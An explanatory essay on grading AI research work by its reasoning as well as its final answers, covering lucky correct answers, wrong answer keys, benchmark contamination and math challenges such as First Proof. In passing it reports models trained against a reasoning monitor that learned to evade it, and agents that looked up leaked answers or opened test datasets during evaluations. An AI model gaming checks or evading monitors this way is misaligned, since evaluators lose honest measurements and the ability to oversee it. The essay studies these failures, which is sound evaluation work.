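# Judging AI Research Work by the Route Taken as Well as the Result

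## What it means to grade a result, a route or both

AI systems now solve physics problems, prove theorems, analyse datasets and run experiments, work that researchers used to do themselves. Grading this work means deciding how much credit it deserves, usually by checking the final result. An evaluator compares the answer with a key, or runs the submitted code against tests, and records a pass or a fail. An evaluator can also examine the route the system took, by reading its reasoning, going through the log of what it ran, or adding up the resources it used. These two ways of grading can give opposite verdicts on the same work.

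*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that was asked how many eigenvalues of a certain physics equation lie below 14. The model correctly answered three, but its argument was wrong. It inferred from a symmetry that every non-zero eigenvalue occurs exactly twice, which is false, and it also used a wrong frequency. The three eigenvalues below 14 are zero, about 11.79 and about 11.85, so the count came out right even though the two non-zero values differ. A second model might solve the equation numerically, find the three values and count them. Both models would give the same answer, and a grader with only the answer key could not tell them apart.

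Lowering the threshold from 14 to 11.8 would separate them, because the right count drops to two, which the false claim can never produce. If the non-zero eigenvalues come in identical pairs, then the total, including the one at zero, is always odd. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a schoolroom example of the same accident. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the correct answer is 1/2.

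Result-only grading scores work by its final output alone, such as an answer, a passed test or a benchmark score. Route-based grading scores how the system arrived at that output: whether the steps are sound, what resources they took and how well people can follow them. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, write a result-only score as M(*a*, *c*) and a route-based score as M(*τ*, *a*, *c*), where *a* is the answer, *c* is the answer key and *τ* is the log of everything the system ran and read back. The route-based score still includes the key because a grader who reads the route usually knows the right answer too.

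Much of the AI research work in 2026 has had no answer key to grade it against. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models attempt ten research-level math questions (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Elsewhere, AI agents (models that run commands, read the results and continue on their own) spend long stretches on experiments whose best possible outcome nobody knows. Benchmarks for research agents grade against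 an anchor, which open problems lack. *Into the Unknown* (2026) points out that the anchor exists each time because a human has already done the work.

### Soundness, cost and legibility

"The route" covers three properties that an evaluator might care about, and a piece of work can have any of them without the others.

Soundness is whether the steps support the conclusion. How often AI work fails this test depends on how strict the grader is. Of the 237 physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 24 had a right answer and at least one false step. When the team checked how each error affected the argument, they found that most were harmless. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra that didn't affect the final answer. Only two, including the eigenvalue count, left the answer without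 a valid argument. A strict grader would therefore count twelve times as many failures as a lenient one. Grading in *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research problems, is fairly lenient. Its graders forgive an error that the solver explicitly corrects, but not an unresolved contradiction in an argument that the question requires. They also grade result and route together. Where the question asks for a derivation, they don't accept a correct final formula alone, but they accept any valid derivation, even one that differs from the reference solution.

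A route can be graded on how much computing, money and human time it used. *Reliable Evaluation of AI Agents for Investment Research* (2026) combines this with soundness under "execution quality", meaning the appropriateness and efficiency of the process. It seems better to grade the two separately, since an analysis can be careful but wasteful, or efficient but right only by luck. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that a system may also produce valuable research while using a great deal of computing or human review. In mathematics, the resources used already vary widely. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays one reporter's comparison between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and a batch of 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

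Legibility is how easily a competent reader can follow and check the work. The Riemann proof is sound, expensive and close to unreadable. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library declared full confidence in it, but Alpöge published no accompanying paper in ordinary language, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes mathematicians scrambling to make sense of the code. The eigenvalue count is unsound, but it is legible enough that the researchers could say exactly where it goes wrong.

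### What graders read, and what they check it with

The simplest thing to grade is the final answer, such as a number, the name of a gene, or the accuracy of a trained model. A model often also produces a trace, which is the reasoning it writes out on the way to the answer. A written proof differs from a trace because it presents the finished argument and usually leaves out the dead ends.

Agents leave an execution record, which many papers call a trajectory. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence of steps that each hold an action, the observation that came back, and the agent's own notes. The observations make the record more useful than a trace, because if an agent writes that it tested an idea on three datasets, a grader can check whether it did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026)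 would also keep the agent's starting instructions and the grading at the end, because nobody can judge whether an agent broke the rules without seeing them.

Even a complete record of a run may not show whether the agent's answer came from the data. Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies a certain cell type in a dataset, after deleting that gene from the data. The agent noticed that the gene, PECAM1, was missing and answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". It got full marks. Here the record revealed that the answer didn't come from the data, but it might not have. Zhang and Li show that for any record, one can describe two agents that would both produce it word for word but behave differently if the data changed, with one following the new evidence and the other keeping its old answer. A grader who sees a single run of each must score them the same, because the records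 are identical. To learn whether the answer came from the data, someone has to change the data and run the agent again. Researchers have a related worry about the faithfulness of traces, which is that the written reasoning may not match what actually produced the answer.

A verifier is any procedure that accepts or rejects work. The easiest to use is an answer key, but its accuracy depends on the person who wrote it. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known collection of very hard questions, and judged the official answer to 16 of them wrong or unphysical. Hidden tests play the same role for software, and like answer keys they check only outputs. They are programs that run the AI system's code to check how it behaves, and the system can't see them.

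An LLM judge, a language model that grades or labels another model's work, can read a long execution record, but it is less certain that it weighs what it reads. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested judges by planting errors in 720 solutions to mathematics problems. Errors in the reasoning that left the final answer correct barely changed how often the judges accepted the work, while changing only the final number to a wrong one cut one judge's acceptance rate to 18%. Shi and colleagues give their judge a much narrower job than grading a whole record. It picks out quotations and answers closed questions, three times each, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the record.

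Human experts remain the standard for most of this, though their judgments vary. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether a solution's final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. A proof checker avoids this disagreement because it is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean, a proof checker that dates from 2013, spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand. However, a person or an AI system must first write the proof in a formal language.

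### When the proof is the product

On a mathematics exam question, the answer is the result and the reasoning is the route. For an open conjecture, mathematicians expect a proof, so the soundness of its steps is part of the result. The route is then the search for the proof, which includes the prompts, the abandoned lemmas, the months of guidance and the cost of computing. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, so blind trial and error can produce a valid proof and a disciplined search can produce one with a gap. Running a proof checker on all 17 million lines of a proof grades the result about as thoroughly as possible, but doesn't grade the search.

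Some mathematicians would object to calling the proof the product. Collas (2026) argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that human understanding is the product of mathematical work, and that theorems and proofs are the residue. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, says that people look to mathematics for understanding as well as for true statements. If they are right, a correct proof that nobody can read does not achieve the main goal, and legibility is part of the result too. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compares AI and human texts and reports that the AI texts put more weight on declaring a problem closed. It adds that a single criterion of success can hide how well each text prepares its result for others to interpret and build on.

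### Measuring, training and relying

People want grades for different purposes, and they can easily argue about the best way to grade without saying which purpose they have in mind.

Measuring a system means estimating how it will do on problems it hasn't yet seen. A lucky answer inflates that estimate. Measurement can also diagnose failures. An agent that spends days improving a model may fail because it chose a poor direction, botched the implementation, or ignored its own results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) scores those stages separately because a final score can't show which of them went wrong.

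Training uses the grade to change the system. If the grade looks only at answers, as Mang and colleagues observe, then training rewards a shortcut just as much as a sound derivation and so strengthens it. The natural remedy is to grade the reasoning as well, but that has a hazard of its own. Yeadon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning, and the models came to produce reasoning that evaded the monitor. A grade of the route that was informative while people only looked at it can lose its value once a system learns from it. (This is one form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the check instead of doing the task.)

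Deciding whether to rely on research means judging one piece of work, such as a theorem to cite or an analysis pipeline to run in one's own laboratory. The system's average score adds little to that judgment if someone can check the work directly, and even a very high average doesn't guarantee that the work is sound if nobody can. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) starts from whether a scientist in the field would trust the agent's solution and use it in place of their own. Where true labels exist, the agent passes if its score is at least (1 − ε) times the scientist's. The evaluators set the tolerance ε for each task in consultation with scientists. This tests only the result, which may well be enough for deciding whether to use a tool that tracks a fly's legs, but it would be a poor guide to how the same agent handles a question where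 no labels exist.

### Two answers

One view is that an evaluator should credit only the result, not the route. Kirgis and colleagues, who disagree with this view, summarize it as "a win is a win". On this view, an agent that succeeds by an unforeseen shortcut has still shown a capability, evaluators shouldn't dictate its methods, and separate tests can deal with safety. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) attributes a version of this view to the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Scott Armstrong, who hold that AI changes only the order of events, so that human understanding of a proof will come some weeks after the proof instead of before it.

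The other broad answer is that a result without a sound and open route is worth less than it looks. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) argue this in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, drawing on more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. By their count, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. They conclude that the process that generated such findings cannot justify them. The models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages may be out of date even if the argument still holds. Kirgis and colleagues instead answer "a win is a win" by arguing that benchmarks are meant to predict behaviour in practice, and that a success that would vanish after a small change in the setting predicts very little. For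 mathematics, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* proposes that a proof not be accepted until someone can explain it.

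## What a correct answer shows about the reasoning behind it

A correct answer is some evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound, and an evaluator can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose an AI system attempts 100 problems. It reasons soundly on 60 and gets all of those right. It reasons badly on the other 40 but gets a quarter of them right by luck. Of its 70 correct answers, 10 rest on bad reasoning, or 14%. On harder problems, suppose the system reasons soundly on only 10 of 100, again getting all of those right, and gets a tenth of the other 90 right by luck. Then 9 of its 19 correct answers rest on bad reasoning, or 47%.

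In general, if *s* is the share of solutions that are sound and *g* is the chance that an unsound one is right anyway, the share of correct answers that rest on unsound reasoning is *g*(1 − *s*) / (*s* + *g*(1 − *s*)). Equivalently, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the reasoning was sound by 1/*g*. In the first case the odds rise from 3 to 2 to 6 to 1, and in the second they rise from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9. Each correct answer on the harder problems was stronger evidence of sound reasoning (a factor of ten instead of four), but it left more doubt because so few of the solutions were sound. If the harder problems had been as easy to guess as the first set, 69% of the correct answers would have rested on unsound reasoning. A correct answer therefore leaves more doubt about the reasoning when the problem is hard, and more still when the answer is also easy to guess.

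### What graders found behind correct answers

The share was far higher for the models of early 2025 than in either example. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by five models to 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven evaluators with olympiad medals or advanced training in mathematics or computer science read them. On problems with a definite final answer, the models were right 31% to 63% of the time, but only 0% to 14% of those correct answers came with a fully correct solution. DeepSeek R1 had the highest accuracy, 63%, but none of its correct answers came with a fully correct solution.

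In one of their examples, the problem is to find all functions *f* for which *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *x f*(*x*) − *y f*(*y*). A model tries a few simple forms, notices that *f*(*x*) = *kx* works, and gives that as its answer. The answer is right, but the model hasn't shown that no other function works, which is most of the problem. Mahdavi and colleagues found that models used trial and error like this, and generalised from a few examples, more often on problems with a final answer than on problems without one. Their grading was strict, since a solution that left out a crucial step could count as partially correct at best. The two highest shares, 12.5% and 14.3%, are one in eight and one in seven, so the counts behind them were probably small.

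The gap between correct answers and correct proofs soon narrowed, though more for some models than others. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 AI-written proofs. When graders required a correct proof as well as a correct answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 200 problems that required only a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro proved nearly 60% of them, while four other models, including o1 and the original DeepSeek R1, proved 15% or fewer. A correct answer can therefore be stronger evidence of sound reasoning from some models than from others.

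Proof problems have no final answer to guess, but someone or something still has to judge the proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, used a program. They had 24 models write, check and repair proofs in a logical notation simple enough to explain in a short prompt. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 6% of the proofs on one writing task, although it had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Luck doesn't explain the contest score, because a blind guess on the AIME succeeds about once in a thousand tries. It is more likely that the contest rewards familiar methods, which are little help with abstract logic in a new notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often wrote proofs containing a bad inference, then rejected the same inference when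 they saw it by itself. Such a model can recognise sound reasoning but doesn't reliably produce it, so one good solution is only limited evidence that its next will be good.

For the models of 2026, the share of correct answers that rest on bad reasoning depends heavily on what counts as bad reasoning. The newest measurement comes from physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct final answer, 24 (16%) had a trace error, meaning at least one wrong step behind that answer. In all, 107 solutions contained a wrong step, and 24 of those reached the right answer, which puts *g* at 22%. The share of all solutions with no error was 55%. These numbers are close to the first example above. But if a solution is unsound only when it has no valid argument for its answer, only 2 of the 154 correct solutions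 were unsound, about 1%.

Both lucky answers were fairly easy to guess, even though the team had left out multiple-choice questions. One was the count of eigenvalues, a small whole number. The other was to a question that asked which properties of a violin change when the player fits a mute to the bridge, and whether the last of them goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude of a vibration decreases, but the question was about its frequency, which also goes down.

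*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports much higher figures for similar models. PhD-level experts labelled 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and put the share of shortcuts at 45.9% in mathematics and 26.5% in physics. Different labelling rules may explain much of the gap. Yeadon and colleagues counted false statements as errors, but not plausible claims that the model left unproved. A model that tries *f*(*x*) = *kx* and stops there has written nothing false, so its solution could pass their test despite the shortcut. Their 1% is therefore better read as a minimum. They also had the correct answers when they built their reference labels, which they say could have made subtle errors in correct solutions easier to miss.

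Even so, solutions with correct answers tend to have sounder reasoning. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to count the defects in solutions that one model, Nemotron 3 Super, wrote for the 2026 AIME. Solutions with a wrong answer had 2.31 fatal defects on average, and those with a correct answer had 0.17. If the panel's judgments are right, an average of 0.17 means that at most 17% of the solutions with a correct answer had a fatal defect.

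### When the answer key is wrong

So far the graders have known the right answer. On research-level problems they sometimes don't, and then a system can lose credit for sound work.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems contributed by experts. Most would take a specialist about a day or less. The team wanted answers that nobody could look up or guess. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its parameters, so that the published answer no longer applied. Where a solution was a formula, the team specified values for its quantities and asked for a number. They graded only the final answers. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, got 49 of the 50 right. The one it missed asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve, and no other agent solved it either.

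The team at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, which lowered its score. When they went back to the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's answer.

Older physics tests have many such errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited six widely used benchmarks and traced 308 reported errors to their source. They attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference solution, 95 to the grading method and only 19 to the model. On one benchmark, a grading program gave GPT-5.6 Sol no credit for the rope tension *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. After the audit, the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the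 auditors dropped the flawed questions and kept 116 of the original 202. On that benchmark they also examined only questions the model had apparently failed, so the audit can't show how often the model got credit for repeating a mistake in the key.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as systems improve. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong, and a system's wrong answers never match them. In every 100 questions, a system that is right on half gives 50 wrong answers and has 2.5 correct ones marked wrong, so about 5% of the marks against it are undeserved. A system that is right on 98% gives 2 wrong answers and has 4.9 correct ones marked wrong, so 71% are undeserved. When a system that strong disagrees with the key, there is good reason to check the key.

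A wrong answer can also come from mostly good reasoning. One question in the audit asks for the sum of the symmetry factors of three diagrams from quantum field theory. In all four attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals instead. A grader that checks only the result gives these attempts zero, the same score as a solution with no correct physics.

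### The case for "a win is a win"

Someone can accept all of these numbers and still grade by results alone. A test score includes some lucky answers, but they should be about as common in the next batch of similar questions. If a system scores 70% on one batch, 70% is a good forecast for the next, whatever mix of skill and luck produced it.

Grading the route also introduces errors, since graders agree less about reasoning than about answers. When physicists and AI models independently labelled the same solutions for Yeadon and colleagues, they agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. Guo and colleagues noticed that their AI judge could reject a proof for using an unfamiliar theorem, even when the proof used it correctly. Such a judge penalises originality, which is a serious fault in a test of research ability.

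A shortcut is sometimes the better method. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of deciding whether two colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match. Anyone who knows that a loop of odd length makes this impossible can look for such a loop and answer at once. Arkoudas and Batzoglou want tests that rule out such shortcuts, because they are trying to measure raw reasoning, but they call shortcuts based on sound theory invaluable in practice.

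Kirgis and colleagues reply that a success predicts little if a small change in the setting would undo it. This applies to the forecast of 70%, which holds only if the next questions are as easy to guess as the last ones, and research questions are usually harder to guess. On questions that can't be guessed, the first system in the worked example would score 60% instead of 70%. The second would score 10% instead of 19%, so its test score would be nearly double its real ability.

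One problem in *TheoPhysEval* adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Two of the weaker agents, running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, got the wrong answer because they used formulas from the original paper that hold only in five dimensions. On the original problem, the same formulas would presumably have given the right answer. Chandra and colleagues caught this mistake by checking final answers, because they had chosen a question on which the bad method fails. Better questions would therefore address some of the worry about lucky answers. Kirgis and colleagues accept this in theory, but they doubt that evaluators can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

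Even a very good set of questions is also limited in what it can predict. Astra's 49 out of 50 is strong evidence that it will do well on the next well-defined calculation. But physicists have to find a suitable question before they can calculate anything, and Chandra and colleagues say that, in their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a simpler and equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics and did not get a full solution to any.

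The objection holds when someone wants only the result and can check it completely. But many checks are less complete than they look. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark. The olympiad problem about functions shows the difference between a complete check and a partial one. Someone who needs just one function that satisfies the equation can substitute *f*(*x*) = *kx*, see that both sides equal *k*(*x*² − *y*²), and use it without caring how the model found it. The substitution doesn't rule out other solutions, though, so someone who needs all of them also needs an argument that there are no others.

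## Contamination: correct answers recalled or looked up

A system can get the right answer without sound reasoning by making a lucky guess or by having seen the answer before. A remembered answer helps only with the question it answers. Suppose a system remembers the answers to 20 of 100 questions and works out 50 of the other 80. It scores 70%, but it would score only 62.5% on new questions.

Answers leak in three ways. The problem and its solution may be in the training data, which for a language model includes much of the public web. The training data may instead contain a close variant, such as the same problem with different numbers, or a document that gives the solution without mentioning the test. Or the system may find the answer during the test, by searching the web or the files it has been given. (A research agent that trains models of its own can also leak test items into those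 models.)

Old public tests are easy to find online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The search flagged 13.8% of the questions because more than 30% of their eight-word sequences turned up in the top five results and the correct answer appeared there word for word. The true share may be higher, because rewording a question breaks up its eight-word sequences. A model could have seen a flagged question, but the flag doesn't show that it did.

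### Memorised steps

Reading a model's reasoning is usually not a good way to catch a memorised answer, because solutions on the web tend to include their working, and a model can memorise that along with the answer.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut test problems off partway and asked models to continue. One problem began "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, completed the question from those words alone, exactly as it appears in the test: "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power?" It then worked through a solution and correctly answered seven, the number of divisors of 24 other than 1. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question and got the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues read more of Qwen's solutions and found reasoning that someone grading the steps would have no reason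 to mark down. It was coherent and even included valid Python code, which the model never ran.

The truncated problems reveal memorization. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of 500 problems, then checked whether they reproduced the missing text exactly and whether their continuations contained the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a set released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

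Some endings are easy to guess, so the method needs a second model for comparison. Given 80% of each problem from the 2025 AIME, Llama completed 10% of them exactly, even though Meta had released it months before the contest. The method can also miss a lot of contamination because it tests memory of the wording. A model that learned from a paraphrase, or that remembers a solution but not the question's exact phrasing, could go undetected. And a model that reproduces the wording may still be able to solve the problem unaided.

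Contamination can mislead researchers about training methods as well as models. Earlier studies reported that Qwen improved at mathematics even when its training rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the gain on MATH-500, then repeated the training on arithmetic problems that a program had just generated. Qwen improved steadily on these problems only when the rewards were correct.

Their explanation is that random rewards made the model more likely to write what it already remembered. Such rewards push a word's probability up about as often as down, but the training algorithm limits how far each update can move it. Once the probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, only downward pushes take effect, and once it falls below 0.8 times, only upward pushes do. Memorised answers consist largely of words that already have a high probability. A word that starts at 85% can never reach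 the upper limit, which would be 102%, but it can still reach the lower one, so on balance its probability rises.

### Fresh questions

Another way to detect contamination is to write a new test that matches the old one and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems that the best models of the time had nearly mastered. People wrote new problems without help from a language model. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 candidates and called the new set GSM1k.

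The comparison works only if the two tests are equally hard. The team matched the tests on number of steps and size of answers, then asked people to pick the new problem out of a group of five. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new test may have been slightly easier.

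Some models still did worse on the new test, by up to 8%. The drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the old test's text, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, and even a model that lost 6% solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think the strongest models may well have seen the old test and learned to solve such problems anyway. The gap between the two tests therefore shows how much contamination inflated a model's score, not whether contamination occurred or which answers the model remembered.

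An easier comparison uses questions from before and after a model's release. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems word for word and none of the 2025 ones. Comparing scores this way is less reliable, because one year's contest may be harder than another's and each AIME set has only 30 problems. If a model has an even chance on every problem, its two scores will differ by 13 percentage points or more over a third of the time through luck alone. A recent question may also come from an older source.

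### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report of a real bug and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's fix. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

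To check the tests, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.

These flaws also make contamination easier to detect. A flaw rate of 59.4% in 138 tasks means about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole set. If a model could pass those only by having seen the original fix, and all the other tasks were sound, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and passing such a task is better evidence of exposure to the fix than of skill. For the same reason, a model that repeats a mistake in an answer key has probably seen the key.

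On one of the 31, the written reasoning did reveal the recall. The tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its trace that the parameter was perhaps added around version 4.1 of the software. The auditors were lucky to find this, because if the model had just used the parameter in its code, the trace would have looked like ordinary programming.

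OpenAI then searched for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the correct fix, and 15 turns to try to get the same details from another model. A judge model labelled the replies, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied the answer. All three models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from its identification number alone. This is strong evidence that the models had seen the material, but the published examples don't show how many points this added to their scores.

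OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit that found about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so its grading was unreliable even though contamination was lower.

### Lookups leave a record

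If a system finds the answer during the test, the search normally appears in its execution record. Kirgis and colleagues list cases from agent logs, including cybersecurity agents that found solutions to their challenges in blogs and web agents that opened the test's dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Coding agents have copied fixes from later versions of the project they were repairing. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "flawed", the research group guards against this in its own runs by cutting off network access and deleting the project's history after the date of the bug report. These measures don't stop a model from recalling an answer it remembers.

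Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, searched such records in three steps. They compared the web addresses in the search results with a list of sites likely to host test questions. For each page the agent opened, they measured the longest stretch of text it shared with the question. They then asked a language model whether the page gave direct evidence for the answer. On one medical test, the third step found 83% of the leaks that human annotators had identified and raised no false alarms, though it flagged only ten cases.

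The share of questions with a leaked answer ranged from about 1% on a recent medical test to 24% on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions that many websites have copied. On another exam, MedQA, the agent's working answer was right in 8% of cases before it opened a page with the leaked answer and in 90% on the following turn.

The effect on the overall score was much smaller. With web search, the agent scored 87% on MedMCQA, and about 85%, calculated from the published counts, on the questions for which it found no leaked answer. Without search, it scored 72%. If the leaked questions were no easier than the others, most of the gain from searching came from ordinary research, which is what such an agent is for. A log helps an evaluator distinguish that research from the use of leaked answers, without banning search and losing the research too.

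Commercial systems often don't provide the log. For Google's Gemini Deep Research, Wang and colleagues had only the final output and the list of pages it visited. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, at least one of those pages contained both the question and its answer. The list doesn't show whether the system used what it found, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it seems to have hardly needed those pages.

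Searching a log for copied text can also miss copied answers. *Agent2World* (2025), which presents a system that writes programs to simulate environments, checked whether the system's web research shared any ten-word sequence with the correct program. It found none in the 50 tasks of two benchmarks. That rules out wholesale copying, but a program with renamed variables might share no such sequence with the original.

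### Secret tests and single-use tests

Keeping the questions secret guards against contamination, but outsiders then can't inspect the questions or check the answer key, and they have to trust the people who hold them. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred expert-level mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for the set and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Someone comparing OpenAI's score with a competitor's would want to know which problems those are.

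Abouzaid and ten other mathematicians built the First Proof challenge from ten questions that had come up in their own research. For each question, one of them had proved the answer but not published it. They published the questions with encrypted answers and gave entrants a week before releasing the key. Models could search the web freely because the answers could not be found there. Now that the answers are public, nobody can use the questions as a clean test again.

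Replacing the questions is slow. The organisers estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable ones a year. They also first tried about 20 candidates on commercial models, which meant sending unpublished questions to the companies whose systems they wanted to test. They turned off data sharing, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI kept them for 30.

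The first round had no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, some of the submitted solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was hard to tell how much of the work was the AI's own. The organisers therefore ran the later rounds themselves. For the third, in October 2026, they gave each of five systems 24 hours with no human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, which makes many calls to several models, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36. Each solved two more problems than the corresponding system had in the previous round. Each round used ten new problems, so part of that increase could be due to the choice of problems.

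Everything from the third round is now public, including First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) with its referee reports and system logs, so the next round in January 2027 needs new problems. Even when a problem's answer is unpublished, a proof may lean heavily on a published argument for a similar problem, which is one reason to grade how well it credits earlier work. The referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

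### Problems without a known answer

A problem that nobody has solved can't have a leaked solution. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. It published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so outsiders have little evidence of how the model reached the rest.

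Listing a problem as "open" often means only that the person who compiled the list doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that the model had found existing papers with the solutions. This literature search was useful, since Bloom hadn't known about the papers, but GPT-5 hadn't discovered the solutions itself.

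A later case was less clear-cut. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for number 281 on Bloom's list, and a reader of the site then noticed that the result followed from theorems published decades earlier. The model's argument was different from the older one, so it probably hadn't copied a solution, but the problem was easier than anyone had thought. To avoid such surprises, Abouzaid and colleagues dropped any candidate question if a trial run with an AI system turned up an earlier answer they hadn't known about.

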